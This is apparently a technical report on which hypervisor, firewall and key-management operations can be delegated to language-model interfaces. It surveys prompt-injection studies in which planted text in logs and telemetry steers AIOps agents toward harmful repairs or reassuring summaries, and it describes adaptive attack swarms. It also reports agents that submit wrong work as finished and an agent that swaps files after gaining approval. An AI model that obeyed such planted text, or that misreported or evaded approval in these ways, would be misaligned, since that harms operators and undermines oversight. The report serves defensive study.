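An attacker usually doesn't need the administrator's help, because the model itself fetches the text containing the false command. Prompt injection can reach an administrative interface through a support ticket, a web page or a tool's description. Even a list of machines may contain text written by an outsider, because a visitor's laptop commonly sends its own name when it joins a network, and the network's records may include that name.

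Web browsers face a related problem because almost every page loads code from elsewhere. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a browser can usually identify the address each script came from and use it to limit what the script may do. A language model has no equivalent way to identify the source of each sentence in a ticket and limit its influence.

In system administration, monitoring data deserves the most attention because administrators rarely think of it as something outsiders write. This data, also called telemetry, consists of the logs, performance measurements and request records that a system produces about itself. When a log-in fails, the system may record the username the visitor typed. When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, it may record the requested address and the browser description sent with the request. Anyone on the internet can therefore put text into these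 records without an account. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, add that security logs are more exposed to planted instructions than documents or web pages are. An attacker who plants text on a web page cannot be sure that the model will visit it, but a security log records hostile traffic by design. The request that carries out an attack can therefore also contain an instruction for the model to ignore that attack.

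### Manipulated telemetry in AI-run operations

Companies already sell language-model agents, known as AIOps (AI for IT operations), that read telemetry, diagnose faults and suggest or apply repairs. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) notes that Cisco and others let administrators ask about performance in a conversation, and that some of these tools then make repairs automatically.

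Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could steer such an agent in three realistic applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The attacker could use only the public side of each application and did not know which model or agent was behind it. The attacker tried to get the agent to recommend or carry out one of three harmful "repairs": adding an untrusted software source, going back to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting.

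The team tested the three applications and three aims with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, running each of the 36 combinations five times for a total of 180 trials. On average, the agent chose the attacker's repair 90 per cent of the time. The rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82 per cent, because the attacker's text reached its records only inside web addresses, which garbled it. GPT-4.1 was somewhat harder to fool than GPT-4o, but the more careful agent design still failed in 82.2 per cent of trials with GPT-4.1.

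These attacks are hard to filter because the successful text looked like a plausible explanation of the fault and did not order the model to change its task. The agent kept doing its assigned job of finding a cause and a repair, but it relied on false evidence. The text also got past three products and research tools designed to detect prompt injection. When the team replaced it with ten standard prompt injections that openly give such an order, none succeeded. The agent identified these injections as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored them in most of the others.

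Another language model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors, though they accept that the others may contain some. Both tested models are well behind those on sale in late 2026. The 90 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the route exists, but it does not reliably indicate how often an attack would work against a current product.

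The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied. An administrator reading the proposal would see accurate facts about their own system next to a harmful recommendation. If the interface can only propose repairs, a person still makes the decision, but the case they read may be more convincing than the one the attacker wrote.

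Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that relies on the regular structure of telemetry. Before deployment, software sends marked text through the application and finds every place where an outsider's words appear in the records. It then writes a template for each kind of record. When the agent requests logs, the software uses these templates to replace outsiders' words with neutral labels, such as "User#12" for a typed username. The same user always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one visitor caused fifty errors. Human investigators can still read the original text.

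With this defence in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. However, the team only reran attacks they already had, and a new attacker would look for a record that the templates missed. The defence also covers only telemetry, so it doesn't stop a hostile ticket or a compromised tool. Even so, it's one of the easier measures to implement, and it works because an agent can usually diagnose a fault without knowing exactly what a stranger typed.

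### When the interface can only read

Nobody in the telemetry experiment would have been harmed if the agent had been unable to suggest or make changes. But an interface that can only read and explain logs may still be vulnerable to planted text. Pandey and Bhujang tested this by giving GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, synthetic security logs and asking it to classify each event, summarise it or recommend a response. The model had no tools, so an attack could succeed only by changing what it told the analyst.

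Without defences, planted text succeeded in 26.6 per cent of cases on average. Marking the log fields as untrusted data cut this to 17.3 per cent, and removing suspicious phrases as well cut it to 13.2 per cent. Restricting the model to a few fixed answers, without the phrase filter, gave the lowest average, 11.8 per cent.

The results behind these averages varied widely with the kind of text. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never changed a classification. Text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator made the model label 68 per cent of the attacks as harmless. That fell to 15 per cent when the researchers marked the fields as untrusted, but rose to 33 per cent when they also restricted the model to a shorter list of answers. The false claim can still influence which answer the model picks from that list.

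Summaries were the weakest point. One kind of planted text succeeded in 96 per cent of undefended summaries, and in 38 per cent when the model had to choose from fixed wording. In the undefended summaries, the model almost always left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless, so software checking for wrong labels would have missed the problem. An administrator who asks "did anything happen overnight?" and gets a reassuring summary may never open the logs.

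Tests of a single small model on artificial logs can't give a reliable success rate for other systems. Pandey and Bhujang also found that such rates go out of date quickly. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier published results, predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92 per cent of the time in undefended classification, but none succeeded against the real model.

### How well do defences hold when the attacker adapts?

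Many tests of prompt-injection defences use a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can study the defence, try an attack, and change it if it fails. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and defences usually perform much worse against it.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve published defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the twelve had reported almost no successful attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on a small open model, where the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. Some of the defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

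An attacker's persistence matters as much as skill. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, working as a coding agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The lower actual rate suggests that attacks failed in some situations however often they were repeated, but an administrator cannot know in advance which ones.

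*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test, conducted at Google DeepMind. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models appear resistant to attacks reused from a public contest in which people tried to inject instructions, with fewer than 1 per cent succeeding. The team then replaced the human attackers with sixteen AI agents, which shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

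The attackers' goals were deliberately harmless. In one scenario, the target model had just booked a tutoring session, and the planted text had to make it record someone's blood pressure. A model might refuse to delete a database because deletion looks dangerous, even if it would follow a stranger's instructions in general. A harmless goal doesn't give the model that reason to refuse, so the test measures only whether it keeps to its user's task.

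| Target model | Resisted 150 attempts by the weakest attacker | Resisted 150 attempts by the strongest attacker | Resisted all attempts by the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

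The percentages are shares of scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon looks fully secure against the weakest attacker but fails in a third of the scenarios against the strongest, which was Argon itself. A test result therefore depends on how strong the attacker is, and it may become outdated when a better model appears. The three models at the bottom of the table offered almost no resistance. Their weights are openly available, which makes them attractive to organisations that want to keep their infrastructure data in-house.

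These figures overstate the danger in some respects. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models. In a separate comparison that left those defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts, while an older automated attack succeeded in 2. The attacking agents also saw the result of every attempt, which a stranger writing into a company's logs normally would not. But Pasquini and colleagues fooled older models without such feedback, and a stranger can send log entries all day at almost no cost. The test covered no model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so its results don't show how the main suppliers compare.

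Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenders should not rely on making the model more resistant. The alternative is a policy gate outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, with a small open model. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. They call this one small data point because they tried a single hand-written attack method on a weak model. Stronger attacks remain untested.

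Some of these outside checks depend on someone labeling which text came from a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues note that the FIDES system treats text as trusted if its label is missing. If a developer connects a new source of logs and forgets to label it, FIDES gives a made-up username in those logs the same trust as the administrator's own request.

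## Which operations on hypervisors and firewalls can be delegated?

A language-model interface can misread an honest request or follow instructions a stranger has planted in text it reads. No current defence rules out either error, so whoever assigns permission levels has to assume that some commands will be wrong. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, examines what must be true before such an agent may move from gathering evidence to proposing or executing a change. Five tests give a workable answer for hypervisors and firewalls.

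### Five tests for an operation

Whether an operation can be delegated depends most on whether it is reversible. An operation is reversible if someone can restore the previous state before the damage spreads, using something the operation didn't destroy. PocketOS didn't meet the second condition, because its visible backups disappeared with its database. Effects outside the system also count. For example, closing a port takes seconds, but it doesn't remove an intruder who has already come through it.

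A tool's blast radius depends on the largest call it will accept, not the usual one. A restart tool that accepts a list of machines has a blast radius of every machine, because one call could list them all. *Giving an LLM the keys to my Proxmox cluster (carefully)* describes a setup that limits each action to one of four physical computers where possible, so that the other three can compensate for a mistake.

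Software should also be able to check an operation's effect before and after it runs. Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, use checkability to decide which network tasks a small in-house model can handle and which should go to a larger outside one. Their checks are fixed tests, based on the request, the answer and the network state, that every correct answer must pass. For example, every place and address in the answer must also appear in the request. An answer that fails a check must be wrong, but a wrong answer can still pass. If a request names two offices and a subnet for each, an answer that swaps the subnets passes this check.

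Masood and Nofal measured how many of the answers their checks accepted were wrong. The share was zero for spotting contradictory requirements, 5.6 per cent for translating requests into rules, and up to 30 per cent for summarising log formats. A check therefore offers little assurance until someone has measured how many wrong answers it accepts.

Some operations weaken the controls that would catch other mistakes. For example, turning off a log may not break anything immediately, but it makes later errors harder to find.

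A ten-minute wait for approval hardly matters for retiring an old server, but it matters a great deal while an attack is spreading. Attackers also fake emergencies, so urgency alone should never raise an operation's level.

### Comparing expected losses

A simple formula puts several of these considerations on one scale:

expected yearly loss = operations per year × error rate × share of errors not caught in time × loss per uncaught error

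All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Operation | Per year | Error rate | Not caught | Loss each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one virtual machine | 2,000 | 2% | 50% | $200 | $4,000 |
| Block one outside address for an hour | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | $40 | $2,000 |
| Delete one virtual machine | 50 | 2% | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Suppose an administrator costs $60 an hour and needs five minutes for a restart and ten for a deletion. Delegating all 2,000 restarts a year would save $10,000, while delegating all 50 deletions would save $500. Administrators also make mistakes, so only losses beyond those they would cause count against delegation. Even if administrators made half as many errors as the interface, delegating deletions would add $25,000 in losses to save $500 in labor.

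Changing the operation can reduce losses more than improving the model. Halving the model's error rate cuts the deletion loss to $25,000. If the platform instead keeps deleted disks for a week and recovering one costs $2,000, the loss falls to $1,000.

The formula has two weaknesses even when nobody is attacking. Because it is an average, it hides rare disasters, such as the one restart in many thousands that stops a hospital's records system during an emergency. It also treats each operation separately, so it omits the harm done when disabling a log lets a larger share of errors in other operations go uncaught.

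Neither the average cost of a wrong block nor the error rate predicts the loss when an attacker can steer the interface. A wrong block costs $40 on average because most wrong blocks inconvenience one stranger for an hour. An attacker will choose to block the company that processes the organisation's card payments, on its busiest day of the year, and the loss might be $200,000. The error rate doesn't help because the attacker can keep trying until something works.

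A better estimate multiplies the chance that any attempt succeeds by the largest loss the permission allows. With a 10 per cent chance over a year, the estimate is $20,000, ten times the figure in the table. Nobody can know the real chance, but an organisation can reduce the largest loss by listing addresses that the interface may never block and capping the number of blocks per hour. Organisations should set fixed limits with the worst permitted operation in mind.

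### Hypervisors

Administrators call each virtual machine a guest and the physical computer that runs it the host. A guest's passwords, file permissions, virus scanner and internal firewall depend on a processor, memory and disk that the hypervisor supplies. Someone who controls the hypervisor can bypass them by copying the guest's disk and reading it on another machine, where the guest's file permissions don't apply, or by copying the guest's memory while it runs. Encrypting the disk from inside the guest protects a stolen copy, but a running guest keeps the decryption key in memory. Some newer processors can hide a guest's memory from the host, though the host can still stop or delete the guest.

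Listing machines changes nothing, so it belongs at the read level. The list would help an intruder choose a target, so the interface should show each user only the machines they could already see.

A snapshot records the state of a guest's disk, which makes later changes easier to undo. But snapshots grow as the guest writes data, and full storage can halt every guest that shares it. The interface can take snapshots without being asked if other software checks the free space and caps their number. These snapshots should leave out the guest's memory, which may contain passwords and keys. Returning to a snapshot is much riskier because it discards everything written since, so the interface should only propose it.

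Restarting one guest interrupts its service for a few minutes and erases any work that existed only in memory. Monitoring software can then check whether the service responds. The interface can be allowed to restart only named guests, one at a time, with no second restart within the hour, so that a wrong diagnosis doesn't lead to repeated restarts.

Migration moves a running guest to another host and is usually easy to reverse. A bad move can put two machines that back each other up on the same host, where a single fault will stop both, and operators may not notice until the fault occurs. Many hypervisor platforms already balance guests automatically and can follow rules that keep such pairs apart, so a model adds little by moving guests itself. It is more useful for drafting a plan to empty a host.

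Deleting a virtual machine should stay at the propose level, and the interface should be able to propose it only on a platform that waits before erasing the disk. The approver should see the machine's exact identifier, when anyone last used it and what depends on it.

Attaching one guest's disk to another lets anyone who administers the second guest read the whole disk unless it is encrypted. A disk from the server that manages staff accounts may include the password database. The operation looks like routine storage work and takes seconds to reverse, but someone may have read the data before the disk is detached. It has legitimate uses, such as rescuing files from a guest that won't start, but they are rare enough for an administrator to handle outside the language-model interface.

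Isolation settings determine which networks a guest can join and which host devices it can use directly. Loosening them usually breaks nothing, so checking that services still respond won't reveal a mistake that an attacker could exploit. The interface should therefore have no tool for loosening them.

Patching the host is harder to classify because a failed patch can stop every guest on the machine, while a missing one may let an intruder break out of a guest and take over the host. The model can compare versions, read the supplier's notes and propose an order of work. Once a person approves it, ordinary update software can move the guests off one host at a time and patch it, stopping at the first failure. Approval adds only minutes to a job that often takes days.

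A tool that runs any command on the host would make these distinctions pointless, because its level has to suit the most dangerous command it accepts. The Proxmox author calls arbitrary command execution the "sharpest edge" of his system and restricts it more tightly than anything else.

### Firewalls

Most firewalls check a new connection against their rules from top to bottom and apply the first match. Explaining a rule is a read operation, but the model also needs to read the rules above it, because a broader one may already have allowed or blocked the same traffic.

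Drafting a rule suits the propose level. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) describes a prototype in which the model fills in a fixed form with the source, destination, protocol, ports, action and times. Ordinary code, not the model, then converts the form into commands for a Palo Alto firewall. This separation helps because similar settings can behave differently on different makers' equipment. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) gives an example from traffic routing. When an operator lists several labels for acceptable links, Juniper equipment accepts a link with any of them, while Cisco equipment requires all of them.

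Taghiyev and Aslanbayli's prototype rejects any rule that allows traffic from every source to every destination, or that lacks a protocol or a network zone. Its other checks only produce warnings. A complete rule that opened the payroll server to all staff would pass, so a person still has to read the draft rule.

Temporarily blocking a single outside address is the best candidate for an operation the model can execute, because the effects are limited and the block may stop an attack in progress. The model should not be able to block the organisation's own addresses or those of its essential suppliers. The firewall should end the block itself, since a model that loses its connection can't remove it.

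Opening an inbound port is different because removing the rule doesn't undo what happened while the port was open. The interface can propose the rule, with a named destination and an end date.

Reordering a firewall's rules can change its behaviour even if the rules themselves stay the same. Suppose one rule blocks all contractors and a new one lets a single contractor reach a file server. The contractor gets in only if the new rule is placed above the block. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) found that 37.7 per cent of the 11,088 access lists in a university network contained overlapping rules with opposite actions, so their order mattered. The figure was about 18.6 per cent after leaving out simple cases, where one rule is an exception to a broader one.

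The model can't tell from the request alone where a new rule should go, because several positions are valid and give different results. Mondal and colleagues instead use ordinary software to find a piece of traffic whose handling depends on which of two positions the rule takes, then ask the administrator which result they want. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so a hundred overlapping rules would need about seven questions. Their prototype, however, handles routing policies rather than firewall rules, and compares only the top and bottom positions.

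Language-model interfaces should not be permitted to disable logging or change management access. Turning off logging is rarely urgent. Management access settings determine who can log in to the firewall, so a mistake there can give an intruder control of every other rule or lock the administrators out.

### One change from request to confirmation

An administrator can also lock everyone out by accident with a change that seems unrelated to management access. Suppose she types, "Stop the guest wireless network reaching the servers." Guest addresses begin with 10.20.8 and the administrators' addresses begin with 10.20.1, but the model drafts a rule that blocks every address beginning with 10.20, including the administrators'.

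Before anyone approves the draft, software simulates the firewall with and without it and lists the traffic that would be treated differently. The list shows that the draft would block both guests and administrators from the servers, although it was meant to block only guests. Batfish, a widely used program for this, uses a network's configuration files to predict which traffic the network would carry.

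The software then tests the draft against invariants, statements that must remain true after any change. This organisation has three: administrators can reach the firewall's management address, guests can't reach payroll, and the firewall can send its records to the log server. The draft breaks the first because the management address is on the server network. The policy gate rejects it, and the model drafts a narrower rule covering only addresses beginning with 10.20.8. The new rule passes, and the administrator approves it.

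However, the simulation relies on outdated records. Last week a technician moved the gateway that administrators use from home to an address beginning with 10.20.8. When the new rule takes effect, everyone working remotely loses access to the firewall, including the administrator who would have to remove the rule.

If a new firewall rule locks out the administrator, a commit that reverts unless confirmed prevents a lasting outage. The firewall keeps the old configuration, applies the change and starts a ten-minute timer. The locked-out administrator can't connect to confirm the change, so when the time runs out the firewall restores the old configuration and access returns. Without the timer, someone might have to drive to the building to fix it. NETCONF, an internet standard for configuring network equipment, includes this function, with ten minutes as the default.

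The timer has to run on the firewall, because software on the other side of a broken connection couldn't send the command to undo the change. The administrator should confirm the change over a new connection, because many firewalls let existing connections continue after a rule changes, and an old session may still work when nobody else can log in. If the model can confirm its own changes, the timer offers much less protection.

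Automatic rollback works for changes that break something people notice. It offers little protection against a rule that lets in too much traffic, because everything still works and the administrator will confirm the change. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) therefore treats rollback as one step among several. The model drafts a proposal, and a separate process simulates it, checks the invariants, authorises it and deploys it in stages.

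### How accurately do models write configurations?

Current models translate short, complete requests very well. In Masood and Nofal's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned 99.2 per cent of 500 requests into correct formal rules without a checker, while the best of seven small models managed 74.0 per cent. Combining all seven with automatic checks, and sending the doubtful 17 per cent of requests to GPT-5.5, raised accuracy to 93.8 per cent. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) found that even the free version of ChatGPT set up routing correctly on a simple network at the first attempt. Gemini came close, but Mistral's LeChat left the routing tables incomplete.

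Models do much worse when a change has to fit into a large existing network. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 broken networks with an average of 16,100 lines of configuration. Each network had several faults, and the models had one attempt with no chance to test their repairs. Batfish checked whether each repair restored the intended traffic without breaking anything that had worked. GPT-5.2 did best, with a complete repair in 25.5 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 24.3 per cent and caused less new damage. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

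Agents that can test their work do better, though on different tasks. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) let agents configure simulated networks and see how the equipment responded. The best agent, DeepSeek-v4-pro, completed 85.2 per cent of 480 tasks. It submitted wrong work as finished in 3.3 per cent of runs, while the smaller Qwen3-32B did so in 37 to 40 per cent. Operators therefore need more than an agent's report that it has checked its work. Liu and colleagues also warn that their tests can miss side effects, such as broken connections outside the task.

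Neither benchmark focuses on firewall rules. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli built a prototype that does, and it passed about 85 per cent of its tests. They wrote the tests by hand, used invented networks and counted any departure from the expected output as a failure.

A syntax check can miss serious errors in access policies written by a language model. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested rules for who may use an application. When a policy was meant to deny something, a model working in one step got the denial wrong 62.5 per cent of the time. Many of these policies compiled without errors but only set a default of "not allowed", with no active rule to deny the action.

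Syntax checks are still worth having. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested models that write intrusion-detection rules and reports that DeepSeek-R1 70B needed an average of 0.76 corrections per rule before the checker accepted the rule. Some rules needed four.

Detecting whether a new request conflicts with an existing policy is harder. A rule that allows one computer looks harmless unless the model knows that another rule blocks the student dormitory the computer belongs to. In *NetInspector*, Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026) tested models on 2,224 artificial cases, 437 of which contained a conflict. They compared a plain prompt with a system that made the model look up group membership, network paths and capacity before deciding.

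| Model | Conflicts missed, plain prompt | Conflicts missed, with lookups | False alarms, plain prompt | False alarms, with lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 19 | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 | 53 | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 | 66 | 11 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 116 | 573 | 83 |

Lookups helped four of the five models find more conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed more conflicts with lookups, but without them it had raised false alarms in about a third of the conflict-free cases. Even the best result left about 4 per cent of conflicts undetected. Zhang and colleagues expect worse results on real networks, and they didn't test deliberate attacks. A model with lookups can be a useful reviewer, but ordinary software should enforce the invariants an organisation must not break.

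### Suggested levels

Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* considers read-only assistance low-risk and limited execution defensible behind strong gates, but is sceptical of systems that repair large networks freely. The levels below, which are judgements based on the five tests, broadly agree. There is less evidence for the hypervisor rows because none of these accuracy studies tested hypervisor operations. Each level is the highest that seems reasonable if software outside the model enforces the limits.

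| Operation | Highest level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| List machines | Read | Changes nothing |
| Take a disk snapshot | Execute within fixed limits | Helps recovery, and software can check free space |
| Return to a snapshot | Propose | Discards everything written since |
| Restart one guest | Execute within fixed limits | Brief effect that monitoring can check |
| Migrate a guest | Propose | May put both copies of a service on one host, and existing software already balances guests |
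| Delete a guest | Propose, with delayed erasure | Permanent once the disk is gone |
| Attach a disk to another guest | Closed | Bypasses the first guest's protections |
| Change isolation settings | Closed | Weakens a control without visible effect |
| Patch a host | Propose | Affects every guest on the host, and approval adds little delay |
| Explain a firewall rule | Read | Changes nothing, though the answer may be wrong |
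| Draft a firewall rule | Propose | Software and a person can check it before use |
| Add an expiring block | Execute within fixed limits | Delay is costly, and limits cap the harm |
| Open an inbound port | Propose, with an end date | Closing it doesn't undo an intrusion |
| Reorder rules | Propose, with a simulation | The effect depends on overlaps that are hard to see |
| Disable logging | Closed | Hides later mistakes and attacks |
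| Change management access | Closed | Can admit an intruder or lock out the administrators |

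## Which operations on keys and secret-bearing logs can be delegated?

A language-model interface can list virtual machines or explain a firewall rule at the read level because neither operation changes anything. This reasoning doesn't extend to cryptographic keys and secret-bearing logs, because reading a secret is itself harmful and fails the test of reversibility as badly as erasing a disk does. An administrator can restart a stopped machine, but the only remedy for an exposed password is to replace it in every program that uses it, and an intruder may have used it before then.

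### Where a secret goes in a conversation

When an administrator pastes a database password into the chat to ask why a connection is failing, the application adds the password to the model's input and usually sends it again with every later turn. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where further copies can end up: the conversation history, execution logs, the assistant's long-term memory, code the model writes, and error messages. A later tool call may send the password to another system, and a voice interface may read it aloud to anyone nearby.

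If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may hold copies too. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) notes that suppliers may retain, log or cache this text even when they don't train models on it. It also cites a fault in ChatGPT that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Titles are less sensitive than passwords, but the fault shows that the separation between customers can fail.

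Secrets also get into conversations without anyone pasting them. In a case that Xia and Park describe, a debugging command listed the programs running on a machine. The list included the full command that had started an experiment. That command contained a cloud key, which then stayed in the agent's transcript.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. They examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, from one marketplace and found credential leaks in 520. Debug output caused 73.5 per cent of the accidental leaks. When a developer prints a token while testing an ordinary program, only someone at the screen can see it, but agent programs feed printed output to the model.

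The transcript therefore becomes a new secret-bearing log. ASD's ACSC recommends recording an agent's prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, but also warns that the secrets gathered in such systems attract attackers. An organisation that follows the recommendation carelessly increases that risk. Kenney and colleagues suggest removing login headers, cookies and web addresses that grant access, while keeping the name of the service, the policy gate's decision and a reference number that links related records. An investigator can then reconstruct what happened without being able to log in.

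If a secret reaches a transcript, the administrator should replace the secret before deleting the copies, since nobody can be sure of finding them all.

### Using a key without seeing it

Models do not reliably protect secrets in their input. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested agents against phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain credentials. When the task told the agents to log in, every model leaked credentials, at rates from 19.9 to 76.7 per cent. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2 to 1.8 per cent, but the share of legitimate tasks it wrongly refused rose from 6.6 to 88.3 per cent, which would make it of little use to an administrator.

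A safer design lets the model request an operation that uses a key without receiving the key. Key-management services and hardware security modules both work this way. Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and do the calculations internally.

Suppose a water company signs the updates for its pump controllers, which install only software with a valid signature. Ordinary software computes a digest of the update, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. The interface sends the digest and the name of the signing key to the key service. The service checks that the interface's credential permits signing with that key, calculates the signature internally and returns only the signature. Each controller checks the signature with the matching public key, which the company can give to anyone. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the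 private key in such a pair never leaves the AWS key service unencrypted.

Decryption follows the same steps, except that the service returns the decrypted data. If that data is sensitive, such as a customer list or another password, hiding the key from the model doesn't keep the model from seeing the data. The service should send the result directly to the program that needs it, bypassing the model.

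Some key service operations release a key. AWS, for example, has one that creates a key pair and returns the private key unencrypted so that a program can use it elsewhere. An interface with blanket permission to use the key service could call this operation and put a private key in the transcript. Permissions should therefore name each allowed operation.

Many outside services require a password or token with each request, so the model can't use them by asking for a signature. It can use them through a credential broker instead. The model names a service and an operation, and the broker checks the request, adds the credential, sends the request to that service's address and passes back the reply.

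In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on a broker of this kind, which their company makes. The agent's code made a successful authenticated request to the software-hosting site GitHub. The credential didn't appear in the code's settings, its own copy of the request or the files the team checked. The broker didn't attach the credential to requests for other addresses, including three sites that return whatever they receive.

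All 16 checks passed, but this was a small test run by the seller. It didn't cover redirects or an attacker controlling the approved service. One connection also failed because the broker put the credential in the wrong part of the request, though nothing leaked.

Brokers are even safer when their credentials expire quickly. ASD's ACSC recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and replacing long-lived secrets with ones that expire when the job ends. If such a credential leaks into an error message, it may be useless by the time anyone reads it. However, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent systems still handle secrets in ad hoc ways.

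### A hidden key can still sign the wrong thing

An attacker who can steer the model can have it request a signature for an altered update without stealing the water company's signing key. Because the request is authorised, the key service issues a genuine signature, and the pump controllers install the update. Disabling the key afterwards stops new signatures but doesn't remove software the controllers have already installed.

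The key service can't prevent this by itself. According to AWS's *Sign*, a caller may send either the message or only its digest. A digest doesn't show what the file contains, so an approver who sees only the digest can't tell a good update from a bad one. The policy gate should compare the digest with the one the build system recorded for the tested update, and show the approver the update's name and version.

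The approval must also cover the exact file. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a gate for agents that run commands. The first version checked only the description of the approved action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the replacement. Tying each approval to the file's contents stopped the swap. Another version blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse approvals, and making every approval single-use raised that figure to 100 per cent. The same rules suit signing, where a reused approval could produce an unwanted second signature.

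Excessive permissions remain a risk even with a broker, because a token that can delete a database can still be used to do so when it is hidden from the model. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats from 1 to 25 before and after adding their broker. By their own judgement, the risk from pasted secrets fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15.

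### Operations on keys

Listing keys is safe at the read level if the list contains only names, owners and dates of last use. As with virtual machines, each user should see only the keys they could already see. The interface should not be able to read a secret's value, even for a user who is allowed to read it another way.

Rotation, which replaces a secret with a new version, is the best candidate for a model to execute. After a leak, delay helps the intruder. The model can start a rotation job that ordinary software runs from beginning to end, so the new value never enters the conversation. Someone should test the job in advance, and the job should confirm that every program has loaded the new version before it cancels the old one. A daily limit on rotations prevents a malfunctioning or hijacked model from repeatedly interrupting a service. For encryption keys, the service also has to keep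 the old version to decrypt existing data.

Creating a key does no immediate harm, but once a program encrypts its records with that key, losing the key means losing the records. The interface can propose a key with a named owner and a stated purpose, so that people are less likely to delete it later as unused.

Granting a program access to a key suits the propose level, and the grant should have an end date. Revoking the grant doesn't undo whatever the program read or signed in the meantime. The interface should never be able to propose more access for itself, because a tired administrator may approve a plausible request. ASD's ACSC also says that agents should not change their own privileges.

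Exporting a key gives up the main benefit of a key service, because anyone with the exported copy can use it without the service checking their permission or recording the use. Operators can have legitimate reasons to export a key, such as moving to another supplier, but none requires a language model.

Disabling a key is reversible and can be useful during an attack, but it stops every program that needs the key, possibly including those the organisation is using to respond. The interface can draft the request to disable the key and list the programs that recently used it, leaving the decision to a person.

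### Waiting periods and several key holders

Deleting a key can destroy far more than deleting a virtual machine, since one key may protect thousands of disks and all their backups. AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* warns that nobody can recover data encrypted under a deleted key, with narrow exceptions for certain copied and imported keys.

AWS deletes a key only after a waiting period, which the administrator sets at 7 to 30 days. The administrator can cancel the deletion until the period ends. The key stops working as soon as the administrator schedules the deletion, so a mistake can cause an immediate outage. This is partly useful, because an outage on the first day, when the administrator can still cancel, is much better than one after the key is gone. AWS also lets customers set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the waiting period.

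The alarm helps only if something tries to use the key. Large systems usually encrypt their data with a separate data key and use the main key only to unlock the data key. A program that unlocked its data key last month may run normally throughout the waiting period and fail at its next restart. An archive that auditors open once a year won't trigger the alarm either. AWS advises customers who are unsure to disable the key until they have confirmed that nothing depends on it. Since that wait can last a year or more, deletion is almost never urgent, and barring the interface from deleting keys causes very little inconvenience.

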